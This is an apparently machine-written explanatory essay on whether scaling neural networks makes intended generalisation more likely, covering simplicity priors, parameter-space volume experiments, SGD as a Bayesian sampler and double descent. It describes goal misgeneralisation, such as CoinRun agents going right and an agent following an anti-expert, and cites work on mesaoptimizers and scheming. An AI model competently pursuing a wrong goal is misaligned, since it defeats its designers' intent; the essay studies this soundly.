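# Does scaling up a neural network make it more or less likely to generalise as intended? Simplicity priors and the Boltzmann-brain analogy

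## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers gather examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the examples, rather than writing the rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence themselves. They then use the network on inputs that were not among the examples. A network generalises if it does well on these new inputs. The intended behaviour is whatever the designers want the network to do on both the examples and the new inputs, even if nobody has spelled it out.

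The question is whether scaling up a network makes the intended behaviour more or less likely. A network with more parameters can represent more mechanisms (internal procedures for computing its outputs) that fit the same examples, including unintended ones. But a mechanism can be possible and still be extremely improbable. Physics permits a working brain to form by chance out of drifting matter, but nobody expects to find one. *Against Boltzmann mesaoptimizers* applies the same reasoning to AI. The dispute is therefore over which mechanisms training favours. The training data cannot settle this, because every mechanism in dispute gives the right answer on all of it.

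### Training, and what it leaves open

Training begins with random values for the parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, takes a small batch of examples, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats with another batch. Writers on this subject often use "SGD" loosely for a family of such methods. DeepSeek, for example, trained most components of a recent language model with an optimiser called Muon and the rest with one called AdamW (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

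Many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. Classical statistics suggests that such a model will predict badly, because it can fit accidental features of its data as well as the underlying pattern. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, note that the statistician Leo Breiman was already asking in 1995 why heavily overparameterised networks do not overfit.

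A model can be able to represent a solution without having any tendency to learn it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with a polynomial, a sum of terms w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to some high power. If the data fall on a straight line, endless combinations of coefficients give curves that pass through every point, and most of these curves swing wildly between the points. Adding a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² to the loss, with γ greater than 1, penalises coefficients on higher powers more heavily. Training then favours the straight line, although the model can still fit a curve if later data require one.

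Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process prefer one solution to another when both fit the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes it in Bayesian terms as a prior over functions, or a weighting of the candidates before any data arrive. A simplicity prior gives simpler candidates more weight. Wilson wrote his penalty down explicitly, but a neural network's preference is mostly implicit in choices such as the architecture, width and depth, so researchers have to find out by experiment or proof what it favours.

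Researchers usually check generalisation by testing the network on examples held back at random. This does not help much here, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Inputs of a different kind are called "out of distribution". In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) varied only arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, in deep-learning systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting predictors did equally well on held-back data but behaved differently on stress tests that probed them in other ways. They call such a training process underspecified. They distinguish this from cases where the data favour the wrong feature, as with a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they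 judged cancerous.

### A three-bit example

A function with a three-bit input and a one-bit output is enough to show the problem. The training set contains only the four inputs whose first two bits are equal (000, 001, 110 and 111), each labelled with its first bit (0, 0, 1 and 1). The other four inputs (010, 011, 100 and 101) never appear in training. A function can give either output on each of these, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training data perfectly.

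Four of the sixteen ignore the third bit. They are "copy bit 1", "copy bit 2", AND (output 1 if both of the first two bits are 1) and OR (output 1 if at least one of them is). The other twelve all depend on the third bit somehow; one of them outputs whichever value is in the majority. On the unseen inputs these five functions give:

| Function | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bit 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
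| Copy bit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of all three bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the designers wanted the learner to find "copy bit 1". A learner that picks at random from all sixteen functions gets half of the unseen inputs right on average. A learner that prefers simple functions rules out twelve of them and picks at random from the remaining four. It also gets half right on average, because "copy bit 1" is right on all four unseen inputs, "copy bit 2" is right on none, and AND and OR are right on two each.

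A preference for simplicity does help once the data contain some relevant information. If we add one example, 100 with the label 1, only two of the four simple functions still fit, "copy bit 1" and OR. Both correctly give 1 on 101, where the random learner still has to guess. If we then add 010 with the label 0, "copy bit 1" is the only simple function left, while four of the original sixteen functions still fit. A learner that prefers simple functions therefore needs fewer examples, but that preference alone cannot identify which simple function the designers intended.

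Mingard and colleagues study the same kind of problem with seven-bit inputs. They train on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) that fit the training data. A learner with no bias among these functions does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target, so a bias can only help if it suits the targets that actually come up.

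Size also doesn't make either of the first two functions more likely than the other. Swapping the first two input bits turns "copy bit 1" into "copy bit 2" but leaves the training set unchanged. So if a network's design and the distribution of its random starting values are the same for both inputs, it must learn the two functions equally often, whatever its size. Real tasks are rarely this symmetrical, and usually one candidate is easier to learn but may not be the intended one.

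### Failing, and succeeding at the wrong thing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game called CoinRun. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards, and the only reward came from reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents generally ignored it and competently passed the obstacles to reach the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had agreed throughout training, much as bit 1 and bit 2 did, but going right seems to have been easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same game to argue that an agent can learn the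 wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one perfectly.

An agent can also fail by no longer acting competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent, whose task is to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map, which they call capability misgeneralisation. When they instead replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully follows it around every obstacle and collects repeated penalties, although it can observe them. This is goal misgeneralisation, and its outcome is worse, because an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1,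 while the agent following the anti-expert scores well below zero.

The word "goal" here implies nothing about the agent's inner life. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. They call a model capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well, though they describe this definition as provisional.

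The distinction matters for the question of scale because an improvement in general ability could reduce the first failure and worsen the second. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the effects of actions and one that scores the results. Better predictions should lead to fewer blunders, but if the scoring is systematically wrong, they also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong result.

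Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into squared bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors are all inconsistent. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but the match is imperfect, because an agent that gets stuck in the same corner on every run also has a large bias, and one would hardly say that it is pursuing anything.

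### What grows when a network scales up

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation ("compute") used in training. For language models, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments of the training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) writes this as C ≈ cND. With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger network is therefore trained on less text.

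*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) illustrates the trade-off by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with an earlier one, Gopher, that used the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on four times as much data and did better across a large range of tasks. Either could be called the scaled-up model, since Gopher has more parameters and Chinchilla was trained on more data.

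Their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule only identifies the lowest training loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than it suggests because small models are cheap to run. "Overparameterised" is also an awkward term for networks trained at this ratio or above. They probably cannot reproduce their training text exactly, so theorems about networks that fit their data perfectly apply to them only by extension. The data are still ambiguous, since underspecification in D'Amour's sense only requires many solutions that are about equally good.

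Even a parameter count can be misleading. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are "active", because the design uses only a fraction of the network for each token. A newer model also isn't necessarily larger in every sense. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI used less compute to train the later model because it concentrated on post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. An experiment that widens a network and holds everything else fixed tests something different from a comparison of one company's successive models, where the data and training methods have usually changed too.

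### What "simple" means

The word "simple" causes at least as much confusion. In one sense, a function is simple if a short program computes it. Its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest such program in some fixed programming language. The choice of language matters. The majority function takes a longer program than AND if it must be built from ANDs and ORs, but an equally short one in a language with a built-in "majority" command. Changing the language alters description lengths by at most a constant, which theorists often ignore. Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, is unsure when this is safe, and in a problem with three bits the constant can determine which functions count as simple.

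Carlsmith often uses "parameter simplicity", meaning that a mechanism is simpler if the network uses fewer parameters to carry it out. This definition needs no outside programming language, and parameters are a resource that SGD actually has to allocate.

Simplicity can also mean volume. The parameter-function map assigns each parameter setting the function it computes, and many settings may compute the same function. A function's volume is the share of parameter space that computes it, under a stated distribution such as the one used to draw the random starting values. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume of a neighbourhood around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same, and they interpret its negative logarithm as a description length. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they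 estimate the chance of hitting that neighbourhood with one random draw at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Training is not a single random draw, so a tiny volume alone is no evidence that training will fail to find a network. It is more useful to compare the volumes of different solutions that fit the same data.

Two functions can be equally simple under some of these meanings but not under another. One example uses a network with a single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, where x₁ and x₂ are the first two bits of the earlier example. The unit can copy a bit with one non-zero weight, but it needs two for AND or OR. If w₁, w₂ and t are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 15% of the draws fit the training data. Of those, 31.5% copy bit 1, 31.5% copy bit 2, 27.4% compute OR and 9.6% compute AND. The programs "x₁ and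 x₂" and "x₁ or x₂" are about equally long and both functions need two weights, but OR has nearly three times the volume of AND. This is because OR needs a positive threshold below both weights, while AND needs one above each weight and below their sum, which happens in fewer draws.

Carlsmith also warns against what he calls "trivial simplicity", which means describing a hypothesis as simple merely because it has a high prior probability. "Simpler hypotheses are more likely" is then true by definition and explains nothing. Similarly, the claim that simple functions fill most of parameter space is circular unless its measure of simplicity makes no reference to volume.

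## 2017–2021: the argument that simple functions fill most of parameter space

### Networks that can memorise but usually don't

In classical learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs depends on the number of functions it can express. For a learner that fits its training data perfectly, one standard bound limits the error rate on new inputs to (ln |H| − ln δ)/m, where |H| is the number of functions the learner can express, m is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A network that can express every Boolean function of seven bits has |H| = 2¹²⁸. With 64 examples, the first term alone is 88.7/64, or about 1.39, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Larger networks can usually express more functions, so the theory gave people reason to expect that they would memorise, storing the training labels without learning any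 pattern behind them.

Real networks can find memorising solutions, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave image classifiers training sets with random labels, and the networks easily fitted them, even when random noise replaced the images. Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, made no qualitative difference. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) recount in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that one network reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, whether the labels were real or random.

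A network that has fitted random labels does no better than chance on new images, because the labels are unrelated to the images. Yet the same kind of network, trained in the same way, does well on new images when the labels are real. Since SGD can reach solutions that memorise the training data, some inductive bias must lead it to ones that generalise better when they exist.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise a few percentage points better than others. The argument about volume addresses the first question. Engineers spend most of their time on the second, adjusting settings such as the batch size (the number of examples in each SGD step).

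### Volume in a memory that holds a program

A simple example is a computer that reads its n bits of memory from left to right. Its programs are self-delimiting, meaning that a program's own bits mark where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another. A program of k bits occupies the first k places, and the remaining n − k can hold anything because the computer never reads them. So 2^(n−k) of the 2^n possible memory settings run this program, a share of 2^(−k).

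With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 settings. A 10-bit program accounts for 1,024 of them and a 13-bit program for 128. If the memory grows to 40 bits, both counts rise about a millionfold, but the shares stay at 1/1,024 and 1/8,192. The larger memory can also hold programs of 21 to 40 bits. Each of these gets less than a millionth of the settings, and together they only occupy settings whose first 20 bits were an unfinished program in the smaller memory. If networks work like this, a larger one can represent many more mechanisms without becoming much more likely to end up with one of the new ones.

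Several programs may compute the same function, and each adds to the function's share. The coding theorem shows that the programs longer than the shortest one together increase this share by at most a constant factor, so a function with description length k has a share of about 2^(−k).

However, there can be as many as 2^k programs of length k, which roughly cancels the smaller share that each one gets, so simple functions as a group don't fill most of parameter space. The claim that they do is right only in the looser sense that each simple function gets far more of the space than each complex one.

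Training data then remove most of the complex functions. A function unrelated to the target matches m yes-or-no labels with probability 2^(−m), so the unrelated functions keep about that fraction of their combined share, while the target keeps its whole share of 2^(−k). Once m is much larger than k, the target and functions very close to it make up most of what is left. The number of examples needed depends on the length of the target's program and hardly at all on the size of the memory. But if two functions differ only on kinds of input that never appear in training, their relative shares stay the same, and a function whose program is five bits longer still has 1/32 of the other's share.

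### From programs to parameters

A neural network doesn't have a program at one end and unused space at the other, so the analogy needs support. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took it from a bound that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for many kinds of input-output map, including the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into. For a network it reads:

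P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

P(f) is the volume of the function f, the probability that randomly chosen parameters compute it. K̃(f) is a practical estimate of its description length K(f), which no algorithm can compute exactly for every function. The constants a and b depend on the network and on how complexity is estimated, but they are the same for every f. Each extra bit of estimated complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's volume by a factor of 2^a.

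The parameter-function map has to meet five conditions. It must be simple compared with the functions it typically produces. A network's map meets this condition because a short recipe describes it: read the parameters, put them into the architecture and evaluate the result on every input. The recipe's length grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, whereas a typical function takes 2^n bits to write down. There must also be many functions and many more parameter settings than functions, and the map must be nonlinear. Finally, the map must not mostly produce pseudorandom outputs. Like the digits of π, these look complex but have short programs, so practical estimates overstate their complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this condition the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report never finding a function with both high probability and high estimated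 complexity.

They also stress that the argument only implies that if some functions take up much more of parameter space than others, those functions must be simple. It doesn't prove that a network has any such bias, so whether real networks do has to be measured.

### Drawing networks at random

Their main experiment used a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. A function of seven bits assigns an output to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew its parameters at random up to 10¹⁰ times, with no training, and counted how often each function came up. If every function took up the same volume of parameter space, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice.

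The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸). By this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and half of the total probability belongs to the top 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ functions, a tiny fraction of them. The formula also makes the most common function 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least common. Most of that range is extrapolation, since probabilities much below 1 in 10¹⁰ can't be measured with 10¹⁰ draws.

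To estimate complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts how many distinct patterns a compression algorithm needs to build the string. All the high-probability functions scored low. They found the same tendency when they used the length of the shortest Boolean formula, or either of two measures of how easily the output changes when some input bits flip. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because the network could now express them. With five and eight layers, the distribution shifted back towards lower complexity.

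They then trained the network on targets of varying complexity. Its error on unseen inputs rose with the target's complexity, and on truly random targets it did no better than guessing.

For images, the researchers fixed a set of pictures and treated each way of labelling them as a function, because nobody can list every function on photographs. They approximated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, the joint bell curve that a randomly initialised network's outputs follow as its layers become infinitely wide. This curve can be computed from the architecture. On ten images of handwritten digits, the approximation closely matched the results of ten million random draws from a real network with 784 units per layer. The researchers then applied it to labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the more probable ones had a lower "critical sample ratio", the fraction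 of images whose label would change after a small alteration to the picture.

They also used the bias to obtain a new bound on error. The PAC-Bayes theorem replaces the count of possible functions with P(U), the probability that randomly drawn parameters fit the entire training set:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1)

Here ε is the expected error on new inputs from the same distribution. The number of parameters doesn't appear. The bound does assume that SGD picks among the parameter settings that fit the data roughly in proportion to volume. For networks trained on 10,000 images with two-way labels, the results were:

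| Images | Network | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

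The bounds are loose, and the two for CIFAR-10 are close to the 50% error expected from guessing. But they rank the three datasets correctly by difficulty, and they rise with the true error as the researchers scramble more of the labels. Working backwards from a bound of 13.4%, one finds that random parameters fit all 10,000 digit labels with a probability of very roughly 1 in 10⁶²⁰, compared with 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰ for coin tosses. The untrained network's bias therefore shortens the description of the labels from 10,000 bits to about 2,050.

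### A case with a proof

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved the bias for a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than zero. They showed that the number of inputs a random perceptron maps to 1, out of 2^n possible inputs, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1.

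The proof depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose the unit has two inputs, with weights of sizes 3 and 1 and random signs. If both weights are positive, the unit outputs 1 on three input strings (10, 01 and 11). If the weights are +3 and −1, it outputs 1 on two strings (10 and 11). If they are −3 and +1, it outputs 1 on only one (01), and if both are negative, it never outputs 1. The four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different count. The same is true for any number of inputs and almost any weight sizes, as long as the distribution of the weights is symmetric about zero.

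Giving each count equal probability makes the probabilities of individual functions very unequal. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so it has the full probability of 2^(−n), or 1 in 128 for seven-bit inputs. A perceptron can express exactly n functions that output 1 on a single input, and these share the same total probability. Far more functions share the probability of each count near the middle. The perceptron is therefore biased towards lopsided functions, the ones the paper's title describes as having low entropy. These functions are also simple in the sense that they have short formulas, because one can describe each by listing its few exceptional inputs.

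Lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity, since the string 010101… is simple but has as many ones as zeros. When Mingard and colleagues compared functions with the same number of ones, they often found a further bias towards strings with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, though its strength depended on the distribution of the weights. They also proved that in infinitely wide networks of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero, every additional layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy.

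### Does SGD choose in proportion to volume?

All of this concerns networks with random parameters. SGD starts at a random point and moves from there, rather than drawing new parameters until a set fits the data. Its chance of ending at a function f depends on how many starting points lead to f, which may not match the volume of parameter space that produces f.

Valle Pérez and colleagues made a first comparison on their seven-bit network in 2018. They used two variants of SGD, because plain SGD failed to fit the data, and found close agreement with some scatter. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues then ran a much larger test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For a training set S, they compared P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD arrives at the function f, with P_B(f|S), the probability that random parameters compute f, given that they fit S. If f fits S, P_B(f|S) equals P(f)/P(S),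 which is f's share of all the parameter volume that fits S.

In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The training set had 10,000 images and the test set had 100. The researchers identified each function by its labels on the test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰, fit the training data. They trained a million networks from different random starting points and drew a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process.

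The two sets of results were very similar. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The two probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and both were vastly greater than the average of 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, which uses no gradient steps.

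These functions are extremely rare if each function is counted once. Over half of the functions that fit the training data make between 47 and 53 errors on the 100 test images, and only about 1 in 10²⁵ makes three or fewer. Far more functions generalise badly than well, but the bias in volume towards those that generalise well is large enough to outweigh this. Mingard and colleagues also found good correlations for several other optimisers, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training and that SGD is not its main source.

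The researchers acknowledge that their claim that SGD avoids functions with many errors as strongly as random sampling does is a conjecture, because these functions are too rare for anyone to observe SGD finding them. They also calculated the volumes for infinitely wide networks and did not measure them in the networks they trained. Experiments from 2022 onwards sample finite networks directly.

There was also some evidence that SGD departs from what volume predicts. The bounds of Valle Pérez and colleagues depend on the assumed variance of the random weights. After training with SGD, the measured variance was about ten times smaller than they had assumed, and using the measured value pushed the bounds above 50%. They suggested that SGD might favour flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, more than volume alone predicts. Mingard and colleagues describe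 smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size and learning rate, which is why the full title of their paper includes the answer "Well, almost".

### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation could have some other cause. One could test this by weakening the bias towards simple functions and seeing whether generalisation suffers, but in ReLU networks changing the starting weights barely affects that bias. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1.

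The behaviour of these networks depends on σ, the standard deviation of the starting weights. When σ is small, similar inputs remain similar as they pass through the layers. Above a threshold, in the chaotic regime, each layer magnifies small differences, so after many layers two similar inputs give unrelated outputs. In their 2023 version, Mingard and colleagues show that with infinite depth, width and σ, every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, so the bias towards simple functions disappears.

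They compared σ = 1 with σ = 8 in ten-layer networks, training on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs. With σ = 1, the bias resembled that of a ReLU network, and the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. With σ = 8, training typically found functions more complex than the target, and the error on simple targets was much higher than with σ = 1. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. Fully connected tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs also generalised worse as σ increased.

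Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions of the network with σ = 8 were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as its average function. This strong bias isn't enough to offset the number of functions with complexity K, which grows as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), all levels of complexity get about the same total, which is close to what they measured for σ = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−αK), with α less than 1, the total at level K grows as 2^((1−α)K). Even with α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

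Raising σ also affects how SGD moves through parameter space, so the weaker initial bias might not be the only cause of the poor results. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without modelling SGD. They multiplied P(K), the probability that random parameters give a function of complexity K, by (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the error of the best few functions at that level and m is the number of training examples. This prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both values of σ. In this small system, at least, most of the effect seems to come from the bias at initialisation.

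### What the bound leaves open

The bound sets only an upper limit on volume, so any function with a large volume must be simple, but some simple functions may have little or no volume. For example, XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, has a very short description, but a perceptron cannot compute it. Parity extends XOR to more bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It can be programmed in one line, yet Mingard and colleagues report that a deep network trained on parity can do worse than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. In the chaotic limit, every simple function has a tiny volume, and the bound still holds.

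A further result is that functions drawn at random tend to lie close to the ceiling. A simple function can still lie far below it, though, and such a function is rarely drawn. Arguing that a behaviour is simple is therefore not enough to show that a network will probably learn it, whether the behaviour is intended or unintended. The argument works better for ruling functions out, because if a mechanism gives rise to a function that really is complex, random parameters will hardly ever produce that function.

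Whether a function is "really" complex depends, again, on the programming language used to describe it. If a change of language shortens a function's description by 20 bits, the function's share in the memory example rises by a factor of about a million. Such a shift matters little when two candidates differ by thousands of bits but a lot when they differ by ten. Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019 that the bound has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. They wrote that its success with small systems and practical estimates of complexity was not yet fully understood.

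The complexity estimates have limits. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, and it is high for the digits of π even though a short program can generate them. On seven-bit functions it agrees fairly well with other measures, but Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for the standard image datasets. On those datasets, the critical sample ratio mostly reflects how smoothly the labels vary from one image to the next, and a smooth labelling may not have a short description.

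The most important limitation for the question of intended behaviour is how the image experiments define a function. In the comparison of SGD with random sampling, a function is a list of labels on 100 test images of the same kind as the training images. Two mechanisms that agree on those images count as the same function, however much they differ elsewhere. In a similar experiment on CoinRun, "go to the coin" and "go right" would count as one function if the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agreement between SGD and random sampling is therefore strong evidence about ordinary generalisation, but it isn't evidence about which of two such mechanisms a network will learn.

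### What the argument implies about size

The original argument implies that a network's size hardly matters. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected a function's volume to change little with the number of parameters once the network can express every function in question. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues gave a rough estimate of the constant a as the logarithm of the number of functions the network can express, divided by the complexity of the most complex one. Adding parameters changes neither number if the network can already express every function, so this estimate also suggests that size matters little.

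In 2025, Mingard and colleagues tested whether being able to represent complex functions harms a learner. They trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and discarded every solution more complex than a chosen limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As the limit rose further, error grew steadily for a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. It hardly changed for the network with σ = 1, because that network almost never learned the complex functions even though it could represent them.

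In the same paper they report that their small networks behaved much like the infinitely wide ones in the Gaussian-process calculations, and they conclude that size is not an important factor in whether networks generalise at all, though width can matter for finer differences in generalisation. Adding layers strengthens the bias towards low entropy in ReLU networks, but it pushes tanh networks with large initial weights further into the chaotic regime, and their error on images rises.

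By then the group had also qualified its claims. They now attribute good generalisation to the match between structured data and a bias of the right strength, and they accept that SGD can add useful biases. One candidate is feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the data during training. The standard infinite-width limits leave this out. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases introduced by the optimiser, beyond the simplicity bias at initialisation. If they are right, the volume of a function at initialisation doesn't fully explain how the largest networks generalise, and size could matter in ways that this argument doesn't capture. Research on "double descent" had already led others to the stronger claim that larger networks find simpler solutions.

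## 2019–2020: the claim that larger networks find simpler solutions

### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Suppose researchers train a series of increasingly large networks on the same examples, training each one until its error on those examples stops falling. The smallest networks can't capture the pattern in the data, so at first extra parameters reduce the error on both training examples and new ones. As the networks approach the size at which they can just fit every training example, known as the interpolation threshold, the test error (the error on new examples) starts to rise, often to a sharp peak. Beyond that size, the training error stays near zero but the test error falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

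The name "double descent" comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, although Wilson traces the phenomenon back at least to 1989. In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues fitted a two-layer network to 10,000 handwritten digits. The first layer kept its random starting values, so training only set the weights on N random features of the input. The test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits. As more features were added, the model improved until it beat the best of the small models, and a version with infinitely many features did better than any finite one.

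When the number of features, N, is larger than the number of examples, many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues used a procedure that picks the set with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When N equals the number of examples, only one set of weights fits, and the resulting function can be erratic. Adding features gives the procedure more sets to choose from, so it can get closer to the smallest norm that any such model could achieve. In a second demonstration, Belkin and colleagues drew curves through ten points. The norm, scaled to allow for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 was visibly smoother. They described a preference for the smoothest fit as a form of Occam's razor and called the functions with smaller norms "simpler".

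Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in the kinds of deep network that engineers use for image classification and translation. Wrong labels in the training data made the peak much higher. With correct labels, the test error on CIFAR-10 only levelled off near the threshold, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it peaked even without added errors. They explain informally that a network at the threshold can barely fit the data, so forcing it to reproduce a few wrong labels ruins its predictions everywhere. A larger network, they suggest, can fit the wrong labels and still do well on other inputs.

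The threshold also depends on the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues define "effective model complexity" as the largest number of examples on which a procedure reaches roughly zero training error. Longer training raises this number, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during one training run. Extra data moves the peak in test error towards larger networks. In one translation experiment, this shift made some models worse with 4.5 times as many training sentences.

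### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discussed these results in two posts in December 2019. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* he suggested that perhaps only one realistic solution fits the data at the threshold, so SGD's inductive bias has almost no effect on the result. Past the threshold many solutions fit, and the bias can determine which one SGD finds.

The second post, *Inductive biases stick around*, draws a stronger conclusion. All the networks past the threshold fit the training data perfectly, so the larger ones' better performance on new data must come from inductive bias rather than from a better fit. If SGD's bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger networks do better because they have found simpler solutions.

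Hubinger suspected that, among networks with zero training error, larger ones would have lower "essential complexity", meaning the complexity left after removing the noise from their trained weights. He didn't say how to measure it. He wasn't claiming that larger networks have shorter exact descriptions, since those would have to include the noise, and trained weights contain a lot of it. A commenter asked whether a person's concept of a dog should be simpler than an image classifier's if he was right. The reply was that the comparison only holds for a fixed dataset, and a person has learned from far more data than any classifier.

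Hubinger was arguing against the idea that inductive biases will stop mattering as AI systems grow. In Bayesian statistics, the prior has less influence as data accumulate, and he had heard people conclude that larger models and datasets would make the biases of training negligible. He replied that every gain past the threshold comes from the implicit prior. One commenter pointed out that more data with a fixed model reduces the prior's influence, but a larger model with fixed data increases it, because training must then select one solution from a larger set using the same data.

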